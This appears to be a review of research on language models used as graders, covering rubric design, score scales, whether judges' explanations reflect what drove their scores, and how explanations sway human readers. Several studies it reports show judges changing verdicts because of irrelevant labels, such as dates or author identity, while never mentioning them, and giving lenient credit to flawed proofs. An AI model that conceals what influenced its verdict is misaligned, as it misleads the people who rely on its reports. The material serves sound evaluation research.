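There is better evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro sometimes did not follow its rubric. A few of the "proofs" contained only the problem statement and an error message, because the model that was supposed to write them produced no text. The experts gave these 0, the score reserved for missing or completely wrong proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, which no reasonable reading of either rubric allows. In one case, it gave credit for including the correct problem context and formatting.

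### The choice of scale

A rubric also sets the range of possible marks, which somewhat affects how judges score. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o, score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks covering subjects such as toxicity, summaries and chat answers. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one rater is consistently more generous than another.

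Agreement between the models' average scores and the students' was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale. GPT-4o alone reached 0.816, 0.760 and 0.810. The 0 to 5 scale did best overall, but only slightly better than 0 to 100. The 0 to 10 scale did best on MT-Bench and the 0 to 100 scale did best on a test of sentence similarity, though each benchmark contributed only 25 items.

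The practical lesson from these results is to avoid treating scores on one scale as simple multiples of scores on another. Li and colleagues changed the range of numbers but allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.5 out of 5 as easily as 7 out of 10. The results therefore don't show that fewer possible marks are better. They also don't show that proofs should be marked from 0 to 5, since none of the items was a mathematical proof.

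Reducing the scale to yes or no loses information that helps in choosing the best of several proofs. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and judges based on o3 tried to pick the best one. The proofs picked by a judge that only labeled them correct or incorrect scored 2.48 out of 7 on average. A judge that gave marks from 0 to 7, using a reference solution, a rubric and the median of five runs, picked proofs that averaged 4.14. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. The second judge had several advantages, so the scale may not explain the whole difference.

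### Yes-or-no items

Another approach is to ask many yes-or-no questions about the same solution and add up the answers. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, use this method to train models. One of their problems gives the equations x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for the value of xy + 1/(xy). The rubric includes these items:

- The solution multiplies the two equations to get a product of 12.
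- It expands the product correctly to xy + 2 + 1/(xy).
- It concludes that xy + 1/(xy) = 10.
- It makes the mistake of leaving out the 2 (a penalty).

Items like these may be easier to judge than a whole solution because each concerns one visible step. The rubric fixes the value of each item in advance, so the judge doesn't have to weigh a missing 2 against an unclear conclusion. A teacher can also check a disputed item without marking the whole solution again.

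Xie and colleagues compared the answers of their judge, the small model GPT-OSS-20B, with those of two of the researchers on 664 items from 100 solutions. The judge agreed with the humans on 89.3 percent of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. When the judge and the humans both named a specific step that an item referred to, they chose the same one 80.7 percent of the time. When the judge marked ten solutions ten times each, its yes-or-no answers agreed with each other 98.3 percent of the time.

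This is encouraging for such a small judge, but the study did not compare these results with whole-solution marks from the same judge, so it doesn't show how much the splitting helped. The problems also had known final answers, and the humans were not independent of the project. Even with 89.3 percent agreement per item, many totals can still be disputed. The solutions had 6.6 items on average, so if errors were independent, the judge and the humans would agree on every item for only about 47 percent of solutions.

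A rubric also favors solutions that resemble the ones used to write it. Solutions with a correct final answer satisfied only 74.2 percent of the recommended steps, compared with 24.7 percent for those with a wrong answer. Some of the steps missing from the solutions with correct answers were probably real gaps, but others may have been unnecessary because the solution took a different route. Xie and colleagues reduce this risk by generating each rubric from several solutions, though all of those solutions come from GPT-5 and may reflect the approaches that model tends to use.

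The opposite problem arises when no rubric item covers the error. A rubric for proving that the sum of two odd integers is even might require the solution to write both integers in the form 2k + 1, add them correctly and factor out a 2. Solution A, which uses the same letter for both integers, would pass all three items. The judge could assess every item correctly and still give full marks to an invalid proof.

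## Whether the explanation reflects how the score was reached

Writing an explanation might help a judge score more accurately even if the explanation leaves out much of what influenced the score. Whether explanations improve accuracy is therefore a separate question from whether they name what determined the score.

### Explaining before or after scoring

An explanation can influence the score only if the judge writes it first. If a judge writes "7" and then three sentences of justification, the score would be the same without them. Dekoninck and colleagues had their proof judges explain first by telling them to end their analysis with a boxed "correct" or "incorrect".

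Chiang and Lee (2023) compared the two orders in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 because few people had access to GPT-4 at the time. The model rated news summaries from SummEval and replies from Topical-Chat, a set of conversations. The table shows the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings, averaged over the four qualities rated in each dataset.

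| What the prompt asked for | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| A number only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| A rating in any form | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Both prompts that required an explanation did better than the one that allowed only a number. Chiang and Lee advised researchers to always ask for an explanation, but they found no significant difference between asking for it before the score and asking for it after.

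Asking for an explanation after the rating can improve the rating, because the request is in the prompt, which the model processes before it rates anything. The explanation itself comes too late to affect the rating. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating tends to give one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are usually closer to human ones.

Part of the gain seems to come from removing the instruction to give only a number. When the prompt allowed a rating in any form (second row of the table), GPT-3.5 usually still replied with just a number, yet its ratings improved considerably. On Topical-Chat, asking for an explanation after the rating brought no further improvement on average.

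### What explaining first can cost

Later studies found that explaining first can also make scores less accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, looked at the probabilities a model assigns to each possible score before it writes one. Researchers normally see only the score it writes, which is often the most likely one.

Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 9. It gives answer A a 60 percent probability of scoring 7 and a 40 percent probability of scoring 8, and answer B a 60 percent probability of scoring 7 and a 40 percent probability of scoring 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie. The probability-weighted average is 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, so A ranks higher on that measure.

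This extra information is often correct. Wang and colleagues tested four judges on MT-Bench and RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. When GPT-4o scored responses without explaining, its most likely scores tied on 17 percent of the RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the averages were right 72 percent of the time, counting any remaining tie as half right.

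Writing an explanation first removes much of this information. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities fell from about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation to about 0.3 after a brief one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model settling on one line of argument, which hides its initial uncertainty. The table shows the accuracy of two of the judges on RewardBench when they scored one response at a time.

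| Judge and how the score was read | Explanation first | No explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most likely score | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o, average score | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most likely score | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average score | 72.7% | 79.3% |

The explanation made little difference for GPT-4o but clearly harmed the small Llama model's results, especially the average. When judges gave numerical scores and the researchers used the average, leaving out the explanation was better in 30 of 40 cases.

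By contrast, when judges had to name the better of two responses directly, explaining first usually helped, though not for GPT-4o on RewardBench. Without an explanation, Prometheus 2 7B, a small judge, fell from 75.4 to 33.4 percent on MT-Bench.

Wang and colleagues generated only one explanation per judgment, whereas Chiang and Lee had averaged 20 ratings per text, each with its own explanation. Averaging probably preserves some of the judge's uncertainty, but it costs much more.

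A brief explanation also differs from long reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested small Qwen 3 models, which can answer with or without a long reasoning stage. On a multilingual version of RewardBench, reasoning raised their average score from 75.6 to 84.5. In the 2023 math test, GPT-4 also made fewer mistakes when it had to solve the problem before grading. Working through a problem can give the judge something to check the answer against, unlike writing two sentences about clarity and detail.

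Deeper reasoning made judges only slightly more consistent in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

Having the judge write its own rubric first helped more, making verdicts change with the order of the answers 16.1 percent less often. Feng and colleagues think judges otherwise apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. These results concern only the consistency of verdicts, and a judge that used the same bad rubric every time would still give wrong ones.

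The order of explanation and score is also harder to interpret with reasoning models. The model may reach a verdict during its long reasoning stage, before it writes the short explanation that the user sees. The explanation may therefore have come after the decision even if it appears above the score.

### Cues that judges do not mention

The usual test of faithfulness is to add a detail that should not matter, such as a label, and check whether it changes the verdict and whether it appears in the explanation. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the early studies did not include this test.

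Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The models compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair, the researchers added a one-sentence label for each text, for example that it was written in 2025 or in 1950. They then swapped the two labels and repeated the comparison.

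GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of the 100 factual pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer in 42. At least 30 verdicts therefore depended on the invented dates. The number could be higher, because opposite changes cancel out in these totals. Gemini's total changed by 16 on the factual answers. Its change of 4 on the stories is too small to mean much with 100 pairs.

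Labels about the author also affected the models' choices. On the stories, Gemini chose the first one 83 times when the labels credited it to a person and the other to a language model, and 61 times when the labels were swapped. On the factual questions, GPT-4o favored answers labeled as coming from "a human expert in the field" over those labeled as coming from an unknown source.

None of the explanations mentioned a label. The judges justified their choices by qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

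The date of a factual answer may be relevant, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date. That might justify the date's effect on the verdict, but it makes its omission from the explanations stranger, because a judge with a good reason to consider the date could have given it. The test's format is a more serious limitation. The judges had to write the verdict first and then a brief reason why the chosen response was better, so the reasons could not have affected the verdicts, and the prompt did not ask for everything that had affected them.

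*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows four contrasting results. The shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped.

| Judge | Label | Shift | Explanations that mentioned the label |
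|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date of a story | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date of a factual answer | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity of a factual answer's author | −3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Gender of a factual answer's author | 2 | 0% |

A label can strongly affect a judge that never mentions it. Qwen3, by contrast, mentioned ethnicity in nearly half of its explanations, but ethnicity did not noticeably change its overall result. Whether an explanation mentions a factor is therefore weak evidence of whether that factor mattered.

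Even the second row does not establish that Qwen3 reported the dates' influence faithfully. The 57 percent covers all of its explanations, including those for verdicts that the dates did not change. A proper test of faithfulness would check whether the explanation mentioned the date in the cases where the date changed the verdict.

Judges mentioned the labels in about 10 percent of explanations for factual answers and 2 percent of those for stories. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates for current models may differ.

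Some biases are easier to see. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges openly favored answers with citations, even fake ones. In such cases, the explanation may be faithful, and a reader can learn from it that the judge relied on a bad reason.

### Labels on nearly identical texts

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, reduced the role of quality by having one language model write two versions of the same summary. Two people checked 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. Five small open models then judged 1,000 pairs under five conditions:

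- with no labels;
- with summary 1 labeled as the work of a language model and summary 2 as the work of an older, extractive program;
- with these labels reversed;
- with placebo labels that carried no information;
- with the reversed labels first, followed by a correction.

The basic prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation of two to four sentences. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1. The judges could declare a tie, but none did with this prompt.

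| Judge | No labels | Labels | Labels reversed | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels that had nothing to do with quality clearly changed the verdicts. The judges were close to an even split without them, but three chose summary 1 every time when the labels were present.

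It is less clear that the judges were responding to the labels' content, and the presence of any label may have mattered more. If they preferred summaries credited to a language model, reversing the labels should have made them prefer summary 2, but all five still preferred summary 1. In one place the paper describes this result as negligible label influence, and in another as strong influence.

When the researchers corrected the reversed labels, the judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases, although the summaries were the same. Some of these changes may have little to do with the labels, since a model may revise its answer simply because someone has corrected it.

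Tapwal and colleagues also tried to measure how labels affected the explanations when the verdict stayed the same, but this evidence is weaker. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checked whether it was closer to a description of the label-favored source or of the other one. Mistral's explanations had the highest average, about 0.43, on a scale where 1 means always closer to the favored source and random choice would give 0.5. The results therefore don't show that the explanations leaned toward the label.

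Their other measure, of how much the explanations changed, ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the paper's formula, these values mean the explanations with and without labels were closer to opposite than to unrelated, which would be surprising for texts about the same summaries. Tapwal and colleagues describe these measures as relative diagnostics and say the results may depend on the scoring method.

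The study also tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, each with a quotation from the text, without giving a verdict. It can't change these notes afterwards, and it must score both summaries using only the notes. The scores then determine the verdict.

With this method, the judges declared a tie in 82 to 94 percent of cases, with or without labels. Gemma, which had chosen summary 1 every time under the basic prompt with labels, now chose it 39 times and the other summary 36 times. People also considered nearly all of these pairs tied, so this is a large improvement. However, a method that produces mostly ties will do well on pairs that deserve ties, so these results do not show how well it would separate a good summary from a slightly worse one.

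Simply naming the four criteria in the prompt was much less effective than Proof-Before-Preference. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the criteria prompt moved 9 to 14 percent of verdicts toward the longer summary, compared with 4 to 11 percent for the basic prompt and at most 2 percent for Proof-Before-Preference. The printed version of the criteria prompt still puts the verdict before the explanation, which may be why it didn't help. All five judges are small models, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

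### False explanations and unfaithful ones

An unfaithful explanation can still be true. Suppose a judge sees Solution A, which uses the same letter for both odd integers, along with a note that a weak model wrote it. The judge rejects the solution because of the note, but writes that the proof covers only the case where the two integers are equal. Although this explanation omits the real cause of the verdict, it describes a real error that a reader can confirm.

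An explanation can also accurately describe how the judge reached its score and still be wrong about the answer. For example, a judge might add up a bill incorrectly, reject a correct answer because it doesn't match that total, and give the mismatch as its reason.

Someone who wants to know whether one proof is correct mainly needs the explanation to be true. Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the judge will do next. The judge that rejected Solution A because of the note might accept the same proof if the note credited it to a professor. Checking the stated error would not reveal this. If the judge looked harder for errors in work by weak models, every error it reported could be real, so checking the others would not reveal it either.

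Kamoi and colleagues checked whether judges' explanations were true on ReaLMistake, their error-detection benchmark. They read five judges' explanations for 20 of GPT-4's responses to each of the three tasks. Explanations from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were relatively good, though both models still made mistakes, especially on the task of writing math problems. The three open models often gave wrong reasons even when their verdicts were right. GPT-4 Turbo did the same on MR-GSM8K.

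A reader can check a rejection more easily than an acceptance. If a judge rejects a proof on the grounds that its fourth line divides by zero, the reader only has to check that line. Accepting the proof implies that no line contains a serious error, and a few true remarks about its structure do not establish that. In one case from *QEDBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 out of 1 to a flawed proof about graphs. Its explanation described the proof as well structured but left out that the proof needed the graph to be connected. A reader who doesn't already know about this condition would find the omission hard to notice.

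Researchers can partly automate how they check rejections when they know where the errors are. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected mistakes. A model got credit only if it named a location that matched a correction or lay inside it, such as a proposition within the proof of a corrected theorem. This is stricter than asking only whether the paper contains an error, but a model could still get credit for naming the right place for the wrong reason, or the wrong proposition within the right theorem.

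Even a true explanation may not justify the score beside it. *QEDBench* reports that judges sometimes identified a fatal error in a proof but still gave it generous partial credit. According to the paper, they treat a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements". In these cases the explanation is useful because it contradicts the score, which a teacher who saw only the number would have no reason to question.

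In the grading method of Ospanov and colleagues, the model argues for every possible mark before it has chosen one. These arguments don't have to be faithful, because there is no choice yet for them to explain. Someone can compare them with the student's text.

One example is a proof about sharing cupcakes. The proof applies Hall's theorem, which gives a condition for matching the members of one group with those of another, but sets up the two groups incorrectly. The defense of 0 points was that this mistake made the use of the theorem meaningless. The defense of 6 points relied on the claim that the student implicitly corrected the mistake halfway through, which nothing in the proof supports.

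When the model graded the proof in the ordinary way, it awarded points for each rubric item separately and missed how the initial mistake affected everything after it. Repeating this didn't help because the marks were all similar. Writing the opposing arguments helped because it exposed a claim that could be refuted from the text.

### Using explanations to find a judge's standards

Explanations can also help researchers find out why a judge disagrees with human raters. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what the speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with math teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the interpretations through an Amazon service, and trained raters scored 60 of them.

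The researchers then read the judge's explanations for the cases with the largest disagreements. In one excerpt, an interviewer exclaims, "oh my god, that's a lot", which a model interpreted as astonishment. The human raters gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness, which in this service means staying close to the source text. Its explanation was that the interpretation introduced information "not explicitly stated".

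Similar comments appeared beside other low scores. Han and colleagues concluded that the judge was penalizing reasonable inferences for going beyond the literal words. The scores alone would have shown that the judge disagreed with people, but would not have suggested this reason.

Amazon defines its faithfulness score as measuring whether a response avoids unsupported information, so the judge may have been applying its instructions reasonably. A researcher who wants to reward interpretation probably needs a different definition more than a different judge.

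However, Han and colleagues go too far when they write that the explanations make the basis of each score transparent. They did not test whether literal wording raised the scores, and one of their examples fits the pattern poorly. The judge gave full marks to an interpretation that a speaker "describes extensive experience as an educator", although the printed part of the excerpt reads only "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay". A researcher could test the effect of wording by writing a literal and a less literal interpretation of each excerpt, having people confirm that both are accurate, and comparing the judge's scores.

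Without such a test, explanations show only the standards that a judge writes down. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o cited clarity and completeness in its explanations but never acknowledged that the dates affected its judgments.

In mathematics, explanations have revealed both overly strict and overly lenient judging. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) describes a judge that marked a proof incomplete for using a theorem the problem hadn't mentioned. The problem didn't forbid this, so the researchers counted the verdict as a mistake. The explanation showed that the judge had applied the wrong standard, which a developer could try to correct in the prompt.

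Ma and colleagues found the opposite problem in their own grading system. When a proof relied on a false general claim, the system often described the claim as lacking justification and gave partial credit. In one case, a solution claimed that an expression is never negative, although simple counterexamples show that it can be. Calling this a missing justification understates the error, because it implies that the student might be able to justify the claim. The system's comment did point to the right place in the proof, so a teacher who tried a few numbers there would discover that the error was much worse than the mark suggested.

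## How explanations affect the people who read them

Readers can draw correct or incorrect conclusions from an explanation, whether or not it is faithful. To find out which happens more often, researchers have to test the readers as well as the judge. The 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues included one direct test of this kind.

### Raters who disagreed with GPT-4

The MT-Bench raters voted before they saw anything from GPT-4. If a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the rater then saw GPT-4's judgment and chose one of three responses: the judgment was reasonable but the vote should stand, the judgment was reasonable and the vote should change, or the judgment was wrong. Raters called the judgment reasonable in 75 percent of these cases. They wanted to change their vote in 34 percent and kept it in the other 41 percent.

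Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better, and one of their examples shows how. A user asked for four headlines about bio-energy that dealt carefully with its ethical dilemmas. GPT-4 criticized one assistant's headlines for never mentioning ethics. A rater who had missed this could reread the headlines and see that the criticism was correct. Such oversights were probably common, since the pay rate implies that raters spent less than two minutes on each question.

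A rater could also have changed a correct vote after reading GPT-4's judgment. In another example from the paper, the question is how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. GPT-4 correctly worked out that x lies between −15 and 5 and listed the integers from −14 to 4, but it counted 20 of them instead of 19, the same wrong total that one of the answers had given. A rater who had voted for 19 would have read several lines of correct algebra leading to the wrong verdict. For some math and reasoning questions, however, raters could see a reference solution.

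The changes behind the 34 percent figure could be correction, persuasion or a mixture of the two. Most of the questions had no established right answer, so nobody knows how many of the changes were improvements. Only raters who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its judgment, so the test could record people moving toward GPT-4 but never away from it. No group saw GPT-4's verdict without the explanation. Some raters may have changed their minds just because a strong model disagreed with them, or because they looked at the answers a second time.

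A better test would also show some raters a judgment defending the opposite verdict. GPT-4 could have written one, as it did when it praised each answer about Japanese business etiquette in turn. If a third of the raters changed their votes whichever verdict the judgment defended, the explanations would be persuading people without informing them.

The next three studies have better controls, but their participants read a model's answer to a question and decided whether to accept it. A judge explains its score for a solution that the reader can also see, so these results apply to judges only by analogy.

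### Exam problems that readers could not solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates online and gave each one eight hard math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants decided whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct decision. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem, because someone who can solve it doesn't need the explanation.

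Each participant belonged to one of five groups of 25, which saw:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning;
- the answer with a summary of that reasoning;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which a different model, DeepSeek-V3, argued that the answer was correct whether or not it was;
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also by DeepSeek-V3.

The last column of the table shows what share of the answers that people accepted were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust.

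| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

People showed the least false trust when they read arguments both for and against an answer. One-sided explanations made people more willing to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, though the effect was much larger for right answers (13.6 percentage points) than for wrong ones (3.8).

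These figures do not fit the paper's own summary very well. In the abstract, Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative", and in the introduction they say that these significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. People who read a one-sided explanation accepted a few more wrong answers but many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues suggest that people who knew so little about the subject couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups some useful information.

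The arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The summaries did too, by smaller margins, although the paper says that only the arguments had both effects.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 decisions about wrong answers, and the largest gap in that column, between 58.0 and 46.9 percent, is about one and a half standard errors. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. Even the best groups were right about 60 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

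Participants said that 83.0 percent of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, but only 56.5 percent of the full reasoning traces did. The traces at least came from R1, the model that had produced the answer. The one-sided explanations came from another model that had seen only the problem and the answer, so it could not know how R1 got there. Chehbouni and colleagues had warned that language models have plenty of face validity, and readers here preferred explanations that only looked like accounts of R1's reasoning.

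Arguments against an answer don't necessarily identify an error. In one example, R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer only listed possible mistakes, such as treating an even function as odd. Objections like these could make people doubt everything, including what they already know. Among participants who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, accuracy was 80.0 percent with the answer alone and 61.5 percent with arguments for and against, although this subgroup was probably small. But the arguments did more than make people doubtful, because in the whole group, people who read both sides accepted more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone.

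### Factual questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 308 adults in the United States, for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering, they read a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, why the right or the wrong answer was correct.

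| What Theta's response contained | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones, even when they saw no explanation. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed.

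Explanations increased readers' agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Like the one-sided explanations in the exam study, they made readers more trusting in general, but more so when the answer was right. With these figures, explanations improve people's overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 70 percent of the model's answers are wrong. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, explanations do more good than harm only when fewer than about 32 percent are wrong.

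Participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer almost the same when the answer was right (an average of 5.52 out of 7) as when it was wrong (5.51). When Theta was wrong, an explanation also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65 to 28 percent. This last effect may matter most to someone checking a grade, because a reader who feels satisfied has less reason to look further.

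Links to sources had a better effect than explanations. On their own, they raised agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link reached the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for people who had links but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked.

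Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained evidence against their own conclusion. The one defending the wrong answer about Brazil, for example, put the country's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it did not. Because the contradictions appeared on only three questions, differences between the questions may account for some of this gap.

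An earlier part of the same study shows how a reader can miss an error in an assumption. Sixteen people worked through questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, so even correct doubling would have given the wrong answer. One participant accepted the answer at first and noticed the problem only after checking sources.

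### Law school test questions

Explanations were much more useful in Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty science and engineering students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. All four groups of students saw the option that ChatGPT-5 had chosen, which was right for six questions and wrong for four, and three of the groups also saw additional material.

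| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and human experts' explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations corrected 47.5 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5 percent for students who saw only its answers. A correction meant rejecting the model's choice and picking the right option. Students with explanations also agreed with far more of the model's right answers. Their overall accuracy was 72.5 percent, and they were the only group to score higher than the model's own 60 percent.

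The sample was small, with 20 students in each group. The paper also reports the same test statistic for the differences in overall accuracy and in corrected answers, so one is probably a copying error. If the 80 decisions about wrong answers in each group were independent, the 20-point improvement would be about 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. But those decisions concern only four questions, so the result may depend on the particular explanations given for those four.

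Cohen and colleagues found that explanations did not improve people's accuracy on visual puzzles, in which they choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Twenty-seven students gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. They could revise their answer at each stage. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the model's answer, and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the model's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

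This experiment separates the effect of a verdict from the effect of its explanation, a comparison that was missing in 2023. When a student's first answer differed from the model's, the student often switched before reading any explanation. The least confident students did so 82 percent of the time and the most confident 36 percent. The tasks are too different to compare these figures with the 34 percent of MT-Bench cases, but the figures show that people will change their minds after seeing only a verdict.

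### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to answer it, so a student can compare each claim in an explanation with the passage. The factual questions required outside information, and Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the web. Palod and colleagues chose people who lacked the knowledge to verify the science.

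The visual puzzles suggest that having the material at hand isn't enough. All the shapes were on the screen, but readers still had to match a written description to a pattern. The explanations may also have been worse, since the model had trouble counting shapes and the researchers had to supply the counts for some puzzles. People also often don't check a claim even when it takes only simple arithmetic, as the contradiction about Brazil shows.

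The explanations also differed in how many answers they covered. For the LSAT questions, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences about how each option related to the argument. A student who doubted the model's choice could read about the alternatives, including the right one. The explanations in the factual study and the one-sided explanations in the exam study each defended a single answer that the researchers had specified. Readers in the exam study who saw arguments for and against could weigh the two sides, and they accepted the fewest wrong answers.

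Differences in payment may also have contributed. The LSAT students earned more for each right answer, while participants in the factual study received a fixed payment. But the exam study also paid for correct decisions, and its participants did little better than chance.

Comparing the three papers cannot settle any of this. Cohen and colleagues point out that even their own two tasks differed in subject, model and type of explanation. An experiment could separate these factors by giving the same readers the same LSAT questions, with explanations that cover either every option or only the model's choice.

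If ease of checking matters, a judge's explanations should help readers more when the judge rejects a proof for a specific flaw than when it praises the proof in general terms. These three experiments did not test that prediction.

### Lists of possible flaws without a verdict

The Open Proof Corpus gave experts a model's comments to use while marking proofs, but left the verdict to the experts. After they had marked several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues added a panel beside each proof with a short summary and a list of up to four possible flaws, the most serious first, both written by the reasoning model o4-mini. For each flaw, the model gave the location, a description and a category, such as a missing edge case or a skipped calculation, and usually quoted the passage.

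o4-mini was instructed not to give a grade, but to include even doubtful flaws and let the human decide. Its prompt also included a warning that if it found no flaws, it probably hadn't looked closely enough. Even a correct proof could therefore come with a list of complaints, so an expert couldn't infer the verdict from the presence of a list. The expert had to check each passage and decide whether the complaint was justified. The expert also received the comments before deciding anything, whereas the MT-Bench raters had already voted when they read GPT-4's judgment.

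The experts said the lists made them considerably faster and better at finding errors, but people can misjudge their own accuracy. In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made participants more confident in wrong answers too.

Dekoninck and colleagues also checked whether the lists had biased the experts. They had o4-mini judge proofs separately and compared how often the experts agreed with its verdicts before and after the lists appeared. They found no significant difference and concluded that the lists had introduced no bias, but they did not publish the figures.

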